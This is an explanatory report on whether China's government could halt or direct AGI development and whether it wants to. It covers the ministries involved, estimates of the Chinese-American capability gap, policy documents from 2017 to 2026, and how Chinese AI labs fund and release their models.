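# Could China's government halt or direct the development of AGI, and would it want to?

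## Who builds and who governs advanced AI in China?

Private companies build most of China's strongest AI systems. They work under a Party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) that has broken up, delayed and redirected whole industries before. The Party-state's influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on whether it can build AGI itself, whether it can stop others from building it, and whether it wants to do either.

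A government may lack the chips and engineers to build advanced AI but still have the licences, courts and police to stop a company from building it. It may also have the power to stop development but choose not to, because it wants the benefits it expects from the technology. Beijing's power to stop development is mostly limited to companies within its jurisdiction, so it cannot order OpenAI to stop.

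### Basic terms

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the goal of American technology companies in nearly the same words. There is no agreed test for AGI, and Chinese documents use several terms for it, so two organisations that claim to be working towards it may mean different things.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Developers produce it in a training run, a period of computation that sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation. The largest runs take more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

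Most of China's leading developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They usually keep the training data and code private, which is why ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, distinguishes open weight from open source. Releasing the weights limits Beijing's control, because it cannot recall a file that people abroad have already copied.

A government that decides to intervene can do so in ways that differ greatly in cost:

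- To halt development is to stop companies from training more capable models at all. The nearest Chinese example comes from outside AI. In the early 2020s the government gutted for-profit tutoring, one of several industries worth tens of billions of dollars that Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, count among its targets.
- To restrict it is to allow development but limit release, export, funding or certain capabilities. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the core technology of China's most advanced models. Companies could go on training them.
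- To redirect it is to move companies' money, chips and staff towards goals the state prefers. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to favour Chinese chip makers, according to Brookings.

### The companies

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet groups for which AI is one business among several. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud service, and its Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama as the most popular open models for other developers to build on. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot, which it has put into a smartphone that can operate apps by itself. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, sells cloud services abroad and has hired Yao Shunyu, a researcher who returned from the United States, as its chief AI scientist.

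The other main developers are younger and much smaller. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its R1 model of January 2025 persuaded many people, including Chinese leaders, that China could compete at the frontier. At the end of 2025 it had about one-twentieth of the staff of the American developer Anthropic, according to Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI. Moonshot, led by chief executive Yang Zhilin, makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax is known for strong models that need comparatively little compute. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their research spending in January 2026 as part of their stock market listings, so outsiders know more about their finances than about DeepSeek's.

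Besides these seven, Baidu, Xiaomi and Meituan train large models, and Huawei designs the Ascend chips that DeepSeek is adopting in place of Nvidia's.

### The Party and the ministries

The Communist Party has authority over the government. The Politburo, about two dozen senior officials under Xi Jinping, and its smaller Standing Committee set overall policy. Below them, the Party's central commissions coordinate fields that involve several ministries. The main commissions for AI cover cyberspace, science and technology, and national security. The State Council, China's cabinet, supervises the ministries and issues national plans, including the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

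Six bodies below that level do most of the daily work that touches AI companies.

| Body | What it controls | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, data and algorithms | Wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning and major investment | Led the security review that undid Meta's purchase of the agent start-up Manus |
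| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Manufacturing, telecoms and software | Runs industrial policy for the sectors that make and use AI hardware |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research policy and funding | Coordinated the 2017 plan; co-wrote the draft export rules of 2026 |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Trade and exports | Keeps the catalogue of technologies that need a licence to leave China |
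| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Civilian intelligence and counter-espionage | Guards against foreign spying and leaks of sensitive technology |

Power has shifted between these bodies more than once. Singer and Sheehan describe MOST as the key agency after 2017, when the government mainly wanted AI to grow. The CAC took over between 2020 and 2022, as leaders came to worry about algorithms choosing what hundreds of millions of people read. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the economy weakened, the Party gave the NDRC a larger role. In their account, Chinese leaders loosen control when they believe the country is behind and tighten it when they feel strong. If that is right, the size of the technical gap with the United States will directly affect what Beijing does.

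### How far behind are Chinese models?

On the broadest tests, Chinese models were about six to eight months behind American ones in 2026. Published estimates range from near parity to nine months behind, mostly because they measure different things.

Comparisons of American and Chinese models usually start with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still listed American models in the top two places, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

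Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country of origin. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. This figure is often treated as equivalent to the seven-month average. Chinese models and open models overlap heavily, since Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, but Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and American companies publish a few open ones. The seven-month average also covers a longer period, going back to 2023, when Chinese developers were still recovering from the surprise of ChatGPT. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the lag between open and closed models at 4.4 months using data on the length of tasks models can complete, as Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 in *China's open-weight AI models are now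 just 4 months behind*.

The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured, and three reasonable methods give different results. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index when it came out in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is eight months if counted from GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 had passed, and five if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not yet reached. The third method converts the distance to the leader into months. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored almost 8 points higher, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so the lag is between six and seven months.

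The choice of test makes a larger difference. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model looked about as good as American models released two months before on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report. It performed like GPT-5, then eight months old, on CAISI's own set, which included tests that no developer could have trained on. DeepSeek scored 90% against 96% for GPT-5.5 on a well-known public set of science questions, but 44% against 78% on an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another. A faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the difference, because CAISI had fixed its list of tests before it saw the results and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions.

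Kimi K3 prompted the same argument in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took the release as proof that China could close the gap quickly, and some evidence supported that view. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model, on 12 of 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) noted that K3 also came third on the independent Artificial Analysis index. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, showed that a model can be close to the frontier in general use but well short of it in a skill that governments care about. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate set of 41 browser flaws, K3 never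 gained full control of the target, while the best American models did in about half the cases.

Percentage estimates are an even worse guide to how long Chinese developers will take to catch up. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models only 3% behind after DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. That figure doesn't show how long closing the 2.3-point gap will take, and models with similar scores near the top of a test can differ widely on harder work.

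The most recent figures suggest that the gap between Chinese and American models has stopped shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published after the release of Fable 5.2, cites an Epoch comparison that puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though a recent change to the index's tests had put Chinese models somewhat further behind. The article also projects a gap of nine months if American companies get better at preventing distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

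Distillation is also why measuring China's lag in months can mislead someone who wants to know what China could do alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (1 December 2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other channels. If the American frontier slowed down, the derived part would have less to draw on. Nobody has measured the split well, so it is unclear how large the gap would be in that case.

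### How large are the largest Chinese training runs?

The largest Chinese models used roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP in training, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by ChinaTalk on 20 October 2026. GPT-4 used about as much in early 2023. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used 5×10²⁶, about 25 times as much, but calls that figure speculative. The main reason for the difference is China's shortage of advanced chips.

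The Chinese figure is accurate only to about an order of magnitude. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and Epoch AI warns that its data may cover Chinese models less completely than others. In an older list, Epoch AI estimates 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, which is above the supposed maximum, but marks the estimate as low-precision. The figure also excludes experiments and abandoned attempts. Epoch AI calculated from MiniMax's and Z.ai's listing documents that final training runs made up less than half of each company's spending on research compute.

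A small training run can still produce a strong model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used an estimated 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, less than one-eightieth of the figure for Grok 4, and scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on the ECI half a year later. Methods had improved in the meantime, and distillation may have helped. Many Chinese developers also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model is used for any given task, so a model with trillions of parameters can still need only modest compute.

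This makes it awkward for a regulator to set a threshold based on training compute. The draft export rules cover models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but no released Chinese model is thought to reach that, and the largest estimate for a Chinese model is a fifth of it. The rules also cover models that reach 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk found that four Chinese models already exceed the parameter threshold.

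## Does the Chinese government want AGI?

China's government wants more capable AI and treats AGI as worth researching, but it has announced no deadline or dedicated national budget for building AGI. Its published targets are for diffusion, the spread of existing AI through industry, government and daily life. Some analysts conclude that Beijing isn't racing towards AGI, while others think it is pursuing diffusion and AGI as parts of one strategy.

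Much of the dispute is over the meaning of one Chinese term, 通用人工智能. The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". An official who uses the term may therefore mean AGI, or only a system that handles many kinds of task, such as a modern chatbot. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) cautions that the term doesn't necessarily carry the connotations of the English "AGI".

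### The documents from 2017 to 2026

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 set goals for China to draw level with its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields of AI by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to the OECD's *NATIONAL NEW GENERATION AI PLAN*, the 2030 goal included an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth ten times as much. A country could meet all of these goals without AGI.

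The plan also lists 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 as a research topic. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) translates this as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and treats the phrase as evidence that AGI was a goal from the start. The phrase is ambiguous, though, because "general" may describe the mathematical models instead of the intelligence. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* finds that the 2017 plan and the documents after it rarely mention general systems.

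In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI. The leadership holds such sessions on subjects it considers important, and state media then publish a summary, which officials study for guidance. Xi urged scientists to venture into the 无人区 ("no man's land") of AI research and called the technology a strategic lever in global competition. He wanted disruptive breakthroughs in theory and methods, which goes well beyond automating factories. The Jamestown Foundation infers that the speech presupposed an ambition to build AGI, but acknowledges that Xi did not use the term 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence").

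The term AGI reached China's top leadership in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) translates the Politburo as saying that China should "attach importance to the development of artificial general intelligence" and pay attention to preventing risks. Officials' next steps suggest that they understood the phrase modestly. A couple of months later, ChinaTalk recounts, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily explained it by contrasting specialised AI with AI that can do several tasks. The industry ministry, MIIT, then made 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) one theme of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The target was data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, while American companies were building clusters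 of 100,000.

Xi returned to the subject at a second study session in April 2025. The readout's headline included the phrase 突出应用导向, translated as "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications" in an English version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The American think tank AEI concluded that Beijing was choosing adoption over AGI. But Xi also told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势 (seize the initiative and win the advantage), and asked for advances in basic theory as well as Chinese chips and software.

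Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* that the readout mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field). But it also left out large language models and generative AI, even though DeepSeek's R1 had made Chinese models famous three months earlier. The omission of AGI is therefore poor evidence that Xi has rejected it.

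The AI Plus (人工智能+) opinions followed in August 2025. "Opinions" are a type of State Council directive that tells ministries and provinces what to work towards. These set a target penetration rate of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for devices with built-in AI (新一代智能终端) and agents (智能体), which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. By 2035 China is to have an "intelligent economy" (智能经济) and an "intelligent society" (智能社会). The motive is largely economic. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* explains that Beijing expects to have fewer resources in the coming decades and needs to get more out of them.

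At Davos in January 2026, Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, said that the AI Plus document mentions neither AGI nor chips (Geopolitechs, *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*). The document does mention chips, in a passage on computing power, but it doesn't mention AGI. Gong added that the government understood the importance of both but put more emphasis on adoption. The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless describes the AI Plus targets as linked to AGI, because it counts agents and large general models as "applied AGI". By that standard, any company that installs a customer-service agent is helping to build AGI, which makes the term too broad to be useful.

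The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, brought the term back in March 2026. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is correct if the 2017 phrase refers to general-purpose models and the Politburo's 2023 statement doesn't count as a policy document. The new wording is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* translates as "exploring pathways towards general AI". The phrase ends a sentence that encourages work on agents, robots and other technologies. Beijing's city government had used nearly the same words in May 2023.

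"Exploring" is a cautious verb, and Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* offers two explanations for it. Chinese leaders may doubt that scaling, the training of ever larger models with more compute, is the only way to more general AI, or they may not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. A less noticed passage supports the first explanation. In its list of brain science tasks, the government promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a firmer verb than "exploring", and the approach differs from the language models that American companies are scaling up.

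The online forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* noted that AGI got less than half a sentence in the 140-page plan and concluded that the drafters probably didn't understand the idea. They may equally have understood it but thought AGI was remote. The rest of the plan mostly concerns the use of AI. AI Safety in China counted 30 mentions of AI, many in wording taken almost directly from AI Plus. The plan for 2021 to 2025 had treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, so Beijing's planning moved towards deployment in the same document that introduced AGI.

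### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that the race to AGI was taking place between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. They saw no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project. Most of Beijing's influential advisers, they wrote, regarded today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They added that the leadership wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports, but had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether it even considered AGI desirable.

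In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate on this position between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic's best evidence is that China has spread its money and chips thinly. An AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they went to many smaller data centres that often stood partly idle. The Skeptic argues that someone would have brought those chips together if Beijing believed AGI was close. The government also made Baidu wait months for permission to release its ERNIE chatbot to the public in 2023, which would be odd if it were racing to AGI.

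The Believer replies that China lacks large clusters because American export controls have kept the best chips out, and that it would build them if it could. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI", and called AI a commanding height in competition between great powers. The Believer adds that prominent Chinese figures have warned about existential risks from AGI, which would make little sense if they thought it impossible. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years, at an event attended by all the main economic ministries.

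The Skeptic has a good answer to the argument about money. The Bank of China's programme comes to $28 billion a year over five years, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, the American data-centre project. The programme also covers robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-altitude aircraft. State banks dislike risky loans, and a company trying to invent AGI is among the riskiest borrowers.

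ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially on government policy, but warned that the debate reflected the situation in early 2025. It would reconsider if the government or large investors began to concentrate resources and changed their public tone.

The Jamestown Foundation argues that the Party doesn't have to choose between diffusion and frontier research. In its view, diffusion gives the Party economic growth and political legitimacy, frontier research gives it control over a technology for which it doesn't want to depend on foreigners, and each helps the other. A document about using AI in factories and hospitals, such as AI Plus, therefore doesn't prove that the Party is indifferent to AGI. This is a reasonable objection to people who treat AI Plus as conclusive evidence.

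The foundation's evidence that the Chinese government actively pursues AGI is uneven. The strongest item is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government set up in 2020 with support from the science and education ministries. Its task is to develop agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is AGI in nearly the usual sense. The foundation also cites provincial competitions, which are much weaker evidence. More than 120 companies entered one in Inner Mongolia in December 2023, and over 300 teams took part in another in Anhui. Both were contests for applications of 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"). AGI did not exist in 2023, so the organisers presumably meant general-purpose models. The foundation also quotes Alibaba's chief executive on the certainty of AGI as a sign of what the Party-state thinks, but company founders and executives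 have their own reasons to say such things.

In September 2026 The Wire China published an article arguing the opposite of one it had carried a year earlier. The new article called it a "misconception" that Beijing's interest in deployment shows China is not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is possible and near. It cited Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which had surprised people who thought Chinese developers weren't working at the frontier. The two models are good evidence about their developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, but weaker evidence about the government, which may tolerate or welcome frontier research without having AGI as its own aim.

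Both sides accept that Beijing wants AI to spread through the economy and that it supports some frontier research. They disagree about whether it would keep funding that research if ordinary industry had no use for the results. So far it has not had to choose, because the same models serve both purposes.

### Budgets, targets and responsibility

Slogans can't settle whether the Chinese government wants AGI, because they are so easy to adopt. When the central government promotes a phrase, ministries, provinces and companies attach it to their projects in the hope of money or approval, including projects they would have carried out anyway. This is why AGI and the metaverse ended up in the same funding round. Promoting a goal also doesn't give the country the ability to achieve it. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, helped to make China a leader in electric vehicles and renewable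 power, but the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, describes its results in aviation and chips as more mixed. Trivium China observes that the state can do only so much to speed up chip development, however much it spends.

Budgets are better evidence, but the largest known sums go to chips. The third round of the state's semiconductor fund was $47 billion, and in December 2025 Bloomberg reported plans for up to 500 billion yuan in further subsidies. A government would spend this money if it wanted AGI, but it would also do so to protect its electronics industry or equip its army, so the spending fits both views.

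In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but AI models are not on the list. The plan provides only for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, which anyone trying to reach AGI by scaling would need. If Beijing built such clusters and reserved them for one or two developers, the case that AGI is central to its strategy would be much stronger.

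The government's stated targets support the same conclusion. None of the Five-Year Plan's 20 headline indicators mentions AI. The closest is the share of the economy that comes from core digital industries, which the plan aims to raise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. AI Plus sets percentage targets with dates for the diffusion of AI, but AGI has no such targets.

The plan also makes no one answerable for progress towards AGI. Eight of its 20 indicators are binding, including forest coverage, air quality, grain capacity and years of schooling. According to EUCLERA's translation of the final chapter, the government will divide up the binding targets and assign responsibility for them, so a provincial leader can get into trouble over forests or smog. For industrial development goals, the government promises only to create favourable conditions. The AI Plus percentages for diffusion are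 not binding either.

The budgets, targets and rules on responsibility suggest that Beijing puts diffusion first. They can't rule out a classified AGI project, which would not appear in a published plan. But Beijing probably hasn't reorganised its economic planning around AGI, because doing so would require the provinces and ministries that take instructions from these documents.

### Are the adoption targets realistic?

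Even the diffusion targets are looser than they appear. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati calls them aspirational. They are meant to guide the efforts of officials and companies, and are not strict performance targets. The State Council gave no guidance on how to measure "penetration", as the United States Studies Centre points out, and it let regions act according to their own conditions.

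In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Singer (2025) expects China to fall short of that goal. He compares AI Plus with Internet Plus, the mid-2010s campaign to bring traditional industries online. Investors then created an average of 238 new venture funds a year, and the products, such as mobile payments and food delivery, already worked. By early 2025, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year. In the second quarter it was $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade. Heavily indebted local governments could not easily make up the difference. AI also takes longer to install. A hospital, for example, may need months or years to fit a model to its procedures, records and legal duties.

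Since Singer wrote, Z.ai and MiniMax have raised money by listing on the stock market, and Chinese models have improved. But this funding doesn't help a hospital buy new software, and Arcesati found that many Chinese AI companies were still struggling to make a profit. She suggests judging the policy by output per worker in each industry, which is harder to inflate than a count of installed robots.

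The government could still announce that it had reached 70%. There is no agreed measure, so officials could count every new phone with a built-in assistant. AI-powered devices also became eligible for consumer subsidies in 2026, according to Trivium China. China might then meet its 2027 target on paper while most factories and hospitals worked much as they had before.

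## How do the aims of Chinese and American AI companies differ from Beijing's?

Several of China's leading AI developers say they are trying to build AGI, which puts their stated goals closer to OpenAI's than to Beijing's. But they have far less money than American companies, and they earn it differently. American developers mostly sell access to closed models, at prices they can charge only while they stay ahead. Most Chinese developers publish their models and earn money by running them cheaply for customers, many of whom are abroad. Their interests conflict most clearly with Beijing's over this foreign business.

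### What do Chinese AI companies say they want?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave the fullest account of his plans in a four-hour online meeting with investors in 2026. A transcript leaked in July, and Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates 13 of the questions and answers. Liang has not confirmed the recording. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, note that Bloomberg has not verified the text, but their sources say DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because reports of his remarks had frustrated Liang. So the transcript is probably genuine in substance, though individual sentences may be wrong.

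In it, Liang describes an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. He told investors that DeepSeek's next model is meant first to help the company's own researchers build the following model sooner, which he called the fastest route to AGI. He said AI cannot yet do this work alone but already helps people a great deal with it. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more of the research, with no single moment at which AGI arrives.

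He thinks the main obstacle is continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after its training ends. He admitted that nobody had found a method that works. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further in a September 2025 speech, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) translates in full. He said that AGI "now appears inevitable" and would be only the starting point for superintelligence. In his account, AI first learns from people, then acts for them by using tools, and finally improves itself by building its own training infrastructure and upgrading its own design. He said AI was now at the second stage. According to ChinaTalk (2025), no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before.

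Wu also had a commercial interest in promoting superintelligence. He predicted that only five or six cloud platforms worldwide could supply the computing it needs, and Alibaba hopes to be one of them. Alibaba is spending 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu promised more. That is a serious commitment, but the data centres could also pay for themselves by running ordinary chatbots and business software.

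Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), a financial report, describes a technical vision of recursive self-improvement called "Fully Self Training". One generation of the company's GLM models would build the practice tasks used to train the next. Models would also produce and check training data, and improve the software that runs them. Some of this has begun. An agent powered by GLM-5.3 helped engineers write the software that serves a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and halved the development time for some components. Z.ai says that many engineers are still involved, and that people and outside assessors will continue to judge the risks.

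OpenAI has a similar goal. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Tencent's position is more mixed. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, hopes to build a lasting organisation in China devoted to AGI, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI researcher leads Tencent's AGI push as China expands AI ambitions*. But Yao also runs Tencent's Hunyuan language model, and at a company conference in June 2026 he discussed industrial applications. Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026) gives that conversation a title about putting AI to practical use.

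Brookings finds that Chinese developers discuss AGI less than American ones do, and names Liang and Wu as exceptions. Others include Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, who called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and MiniMax's Yan Junjie, who compared the road to AGI to the Long March, both quoted by the Believer in ChinaTalk's 2025 debate. With Z.ai and Tencent, the exceptions make up six of China's seven main developers. Baidu's Robin Li was sceptical, saying that nobody yet knew how to reach that level of intelligence.

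Founders have reason to exaggerate their aims, since grand ones attract researchers and investors. Even so, their stated aims go far beyond the Five-Year Plan, which refers only to "exploring" pathways to general AI.

### Why do Chinese companies publish their weights?

A company that gives its model away can still charge for running it. DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them for free, so a bank can install one on its own computers without paying DeepSeek. The company charges customers who use the models on DeepSeek's computers through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. They pay by the token, a fragment of text. Many prefer this to running a model themselves, because a model with a trillion parameters needs expensive chips and skilled staff.

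Liang spoke of a few hundred million dollars in revenue from business customers in 2026. He said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could support itself as a listed company by selling API access.

Z.ai reported revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million) for the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. Its open platform and API brought in 86.5% of that, while the share from installing models on customers' own premises fell to 13.5%, from 85% a year earlier. The company argues that open weights help this business because they put its models to use in more real tasks, and the feedback improves the next version.

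Alibaba uses Qwen to sell cloud computing. Wu wants it to become the "Android" of the AI era. Google lets phone manufacturers use Android for free and earns money from the services that run on it. In an earlier interview quoted in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, Liang also called open source more a cultural practice than a business one, and said that it gives a company soft power.

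The disadvantage is that anyone else can sell the same model. Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 to its own cloud customers, and the licence doesn't require it to pay DeepSeek. This competition keeps prices low. According to Global Times (2026), a Party newspaper, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro in autumn 2026, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. Liang expects only three or four Chinese developers to survive, with reasonable profits but no windfalls.

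Low prices are not inevitable, however. Z.ai roughly doubled its average API price during 2026 while use of its platform grew more than fortyfold. It still lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of the year, when it spent more than twice its revenue on research. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026) reports that the company lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million.

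A company that is behind has good reason to release its model weights, because it has fewer secrets worth protecting and free weights attract users who would otherwise choose the leader. A Chinese developer that overtook the Americans would have more reason to keep its best model closed, as Alibaba already does with some of its models. DeepSeek may be an exception. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company's most advanced models would probably stay open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

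### What are foreign users and investors worth?

Selling abroad lets Chinese developers escape some of the price competition at home, where a buyer compares DeepSeek's price with those of half a dozen Chinese rivals. A buyer in California compares it with Anthropic's. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap". In October 2026 Amazon began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers. Meta reportedly used Qwen and other models to help train one of its own systems.

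Foreign use also brings attention that a small company could not afford to buy. In 2026 Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two platforms popular with developers, under the name Ox-Alpha. The company says it became the most used model on both within a week, although users did not know who had made it.

Foreign capital matters less to DeepSeek than it did to earlier Chinese start-ups. Its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). The newsletter Sinocism reports that Liang put in 20 billion himself and Tencent put in 10 billion. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of Beijing's main vehicles for investing in AI, contributed 1 billion, or about 2% of the total.

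That small state investment seems to conflict with Liang's reported remark that the government "won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk takes him to mean that Beijing would not rescue DeepSeek if it failed, and thinks he was reassuring investors about the company's finances.

Companies without a billionaire founder have fewer options. Z.ai raised money by listing in Hong Kong, where foreigners can buy its shares. The owners of a young start-up may profit most by selling it to a foreign company, as Meta's attempted purchase of Manus suggested.

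### How do American companies pay for frontier models?

American companies are spending far more than any Chinese company. Brookings put the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion. After their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the four companies' planned capital spending at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. That averages roughly $180 billion each, or ten times the annual spending in Alibaba's plan. The true ratio may be smaller, since Alibaba's plan dates from 2025 and Wu promised to add to it.

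The difference in revenue is even larger. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of more than $65 billion. In September, Axios put OpenAI's rate near $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. Even if both figures are too high by half, each company earns more than a hundred times as much as Z.ai did in the first half of the year.

Most of that money depends on being ahead. A customer will pay Anthropic five times DeepSeek's price only for work that the cheaper model can't do well. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so a model that earns well today will soon have a much cheaper substitute. An American developer that stopped improving its models would have to cut its prices or lose customers, while still paying for its data centres.

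Investors add to the pressure. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. DeepSeek's June round valued it at about $54 billion. Liang told his investors that model companies could not keep most of the profits from AI, because competitors differ only in time and cost. If he is right, OpenAI can justify its valuation only by staying so far ahead that customers have no good substitute.

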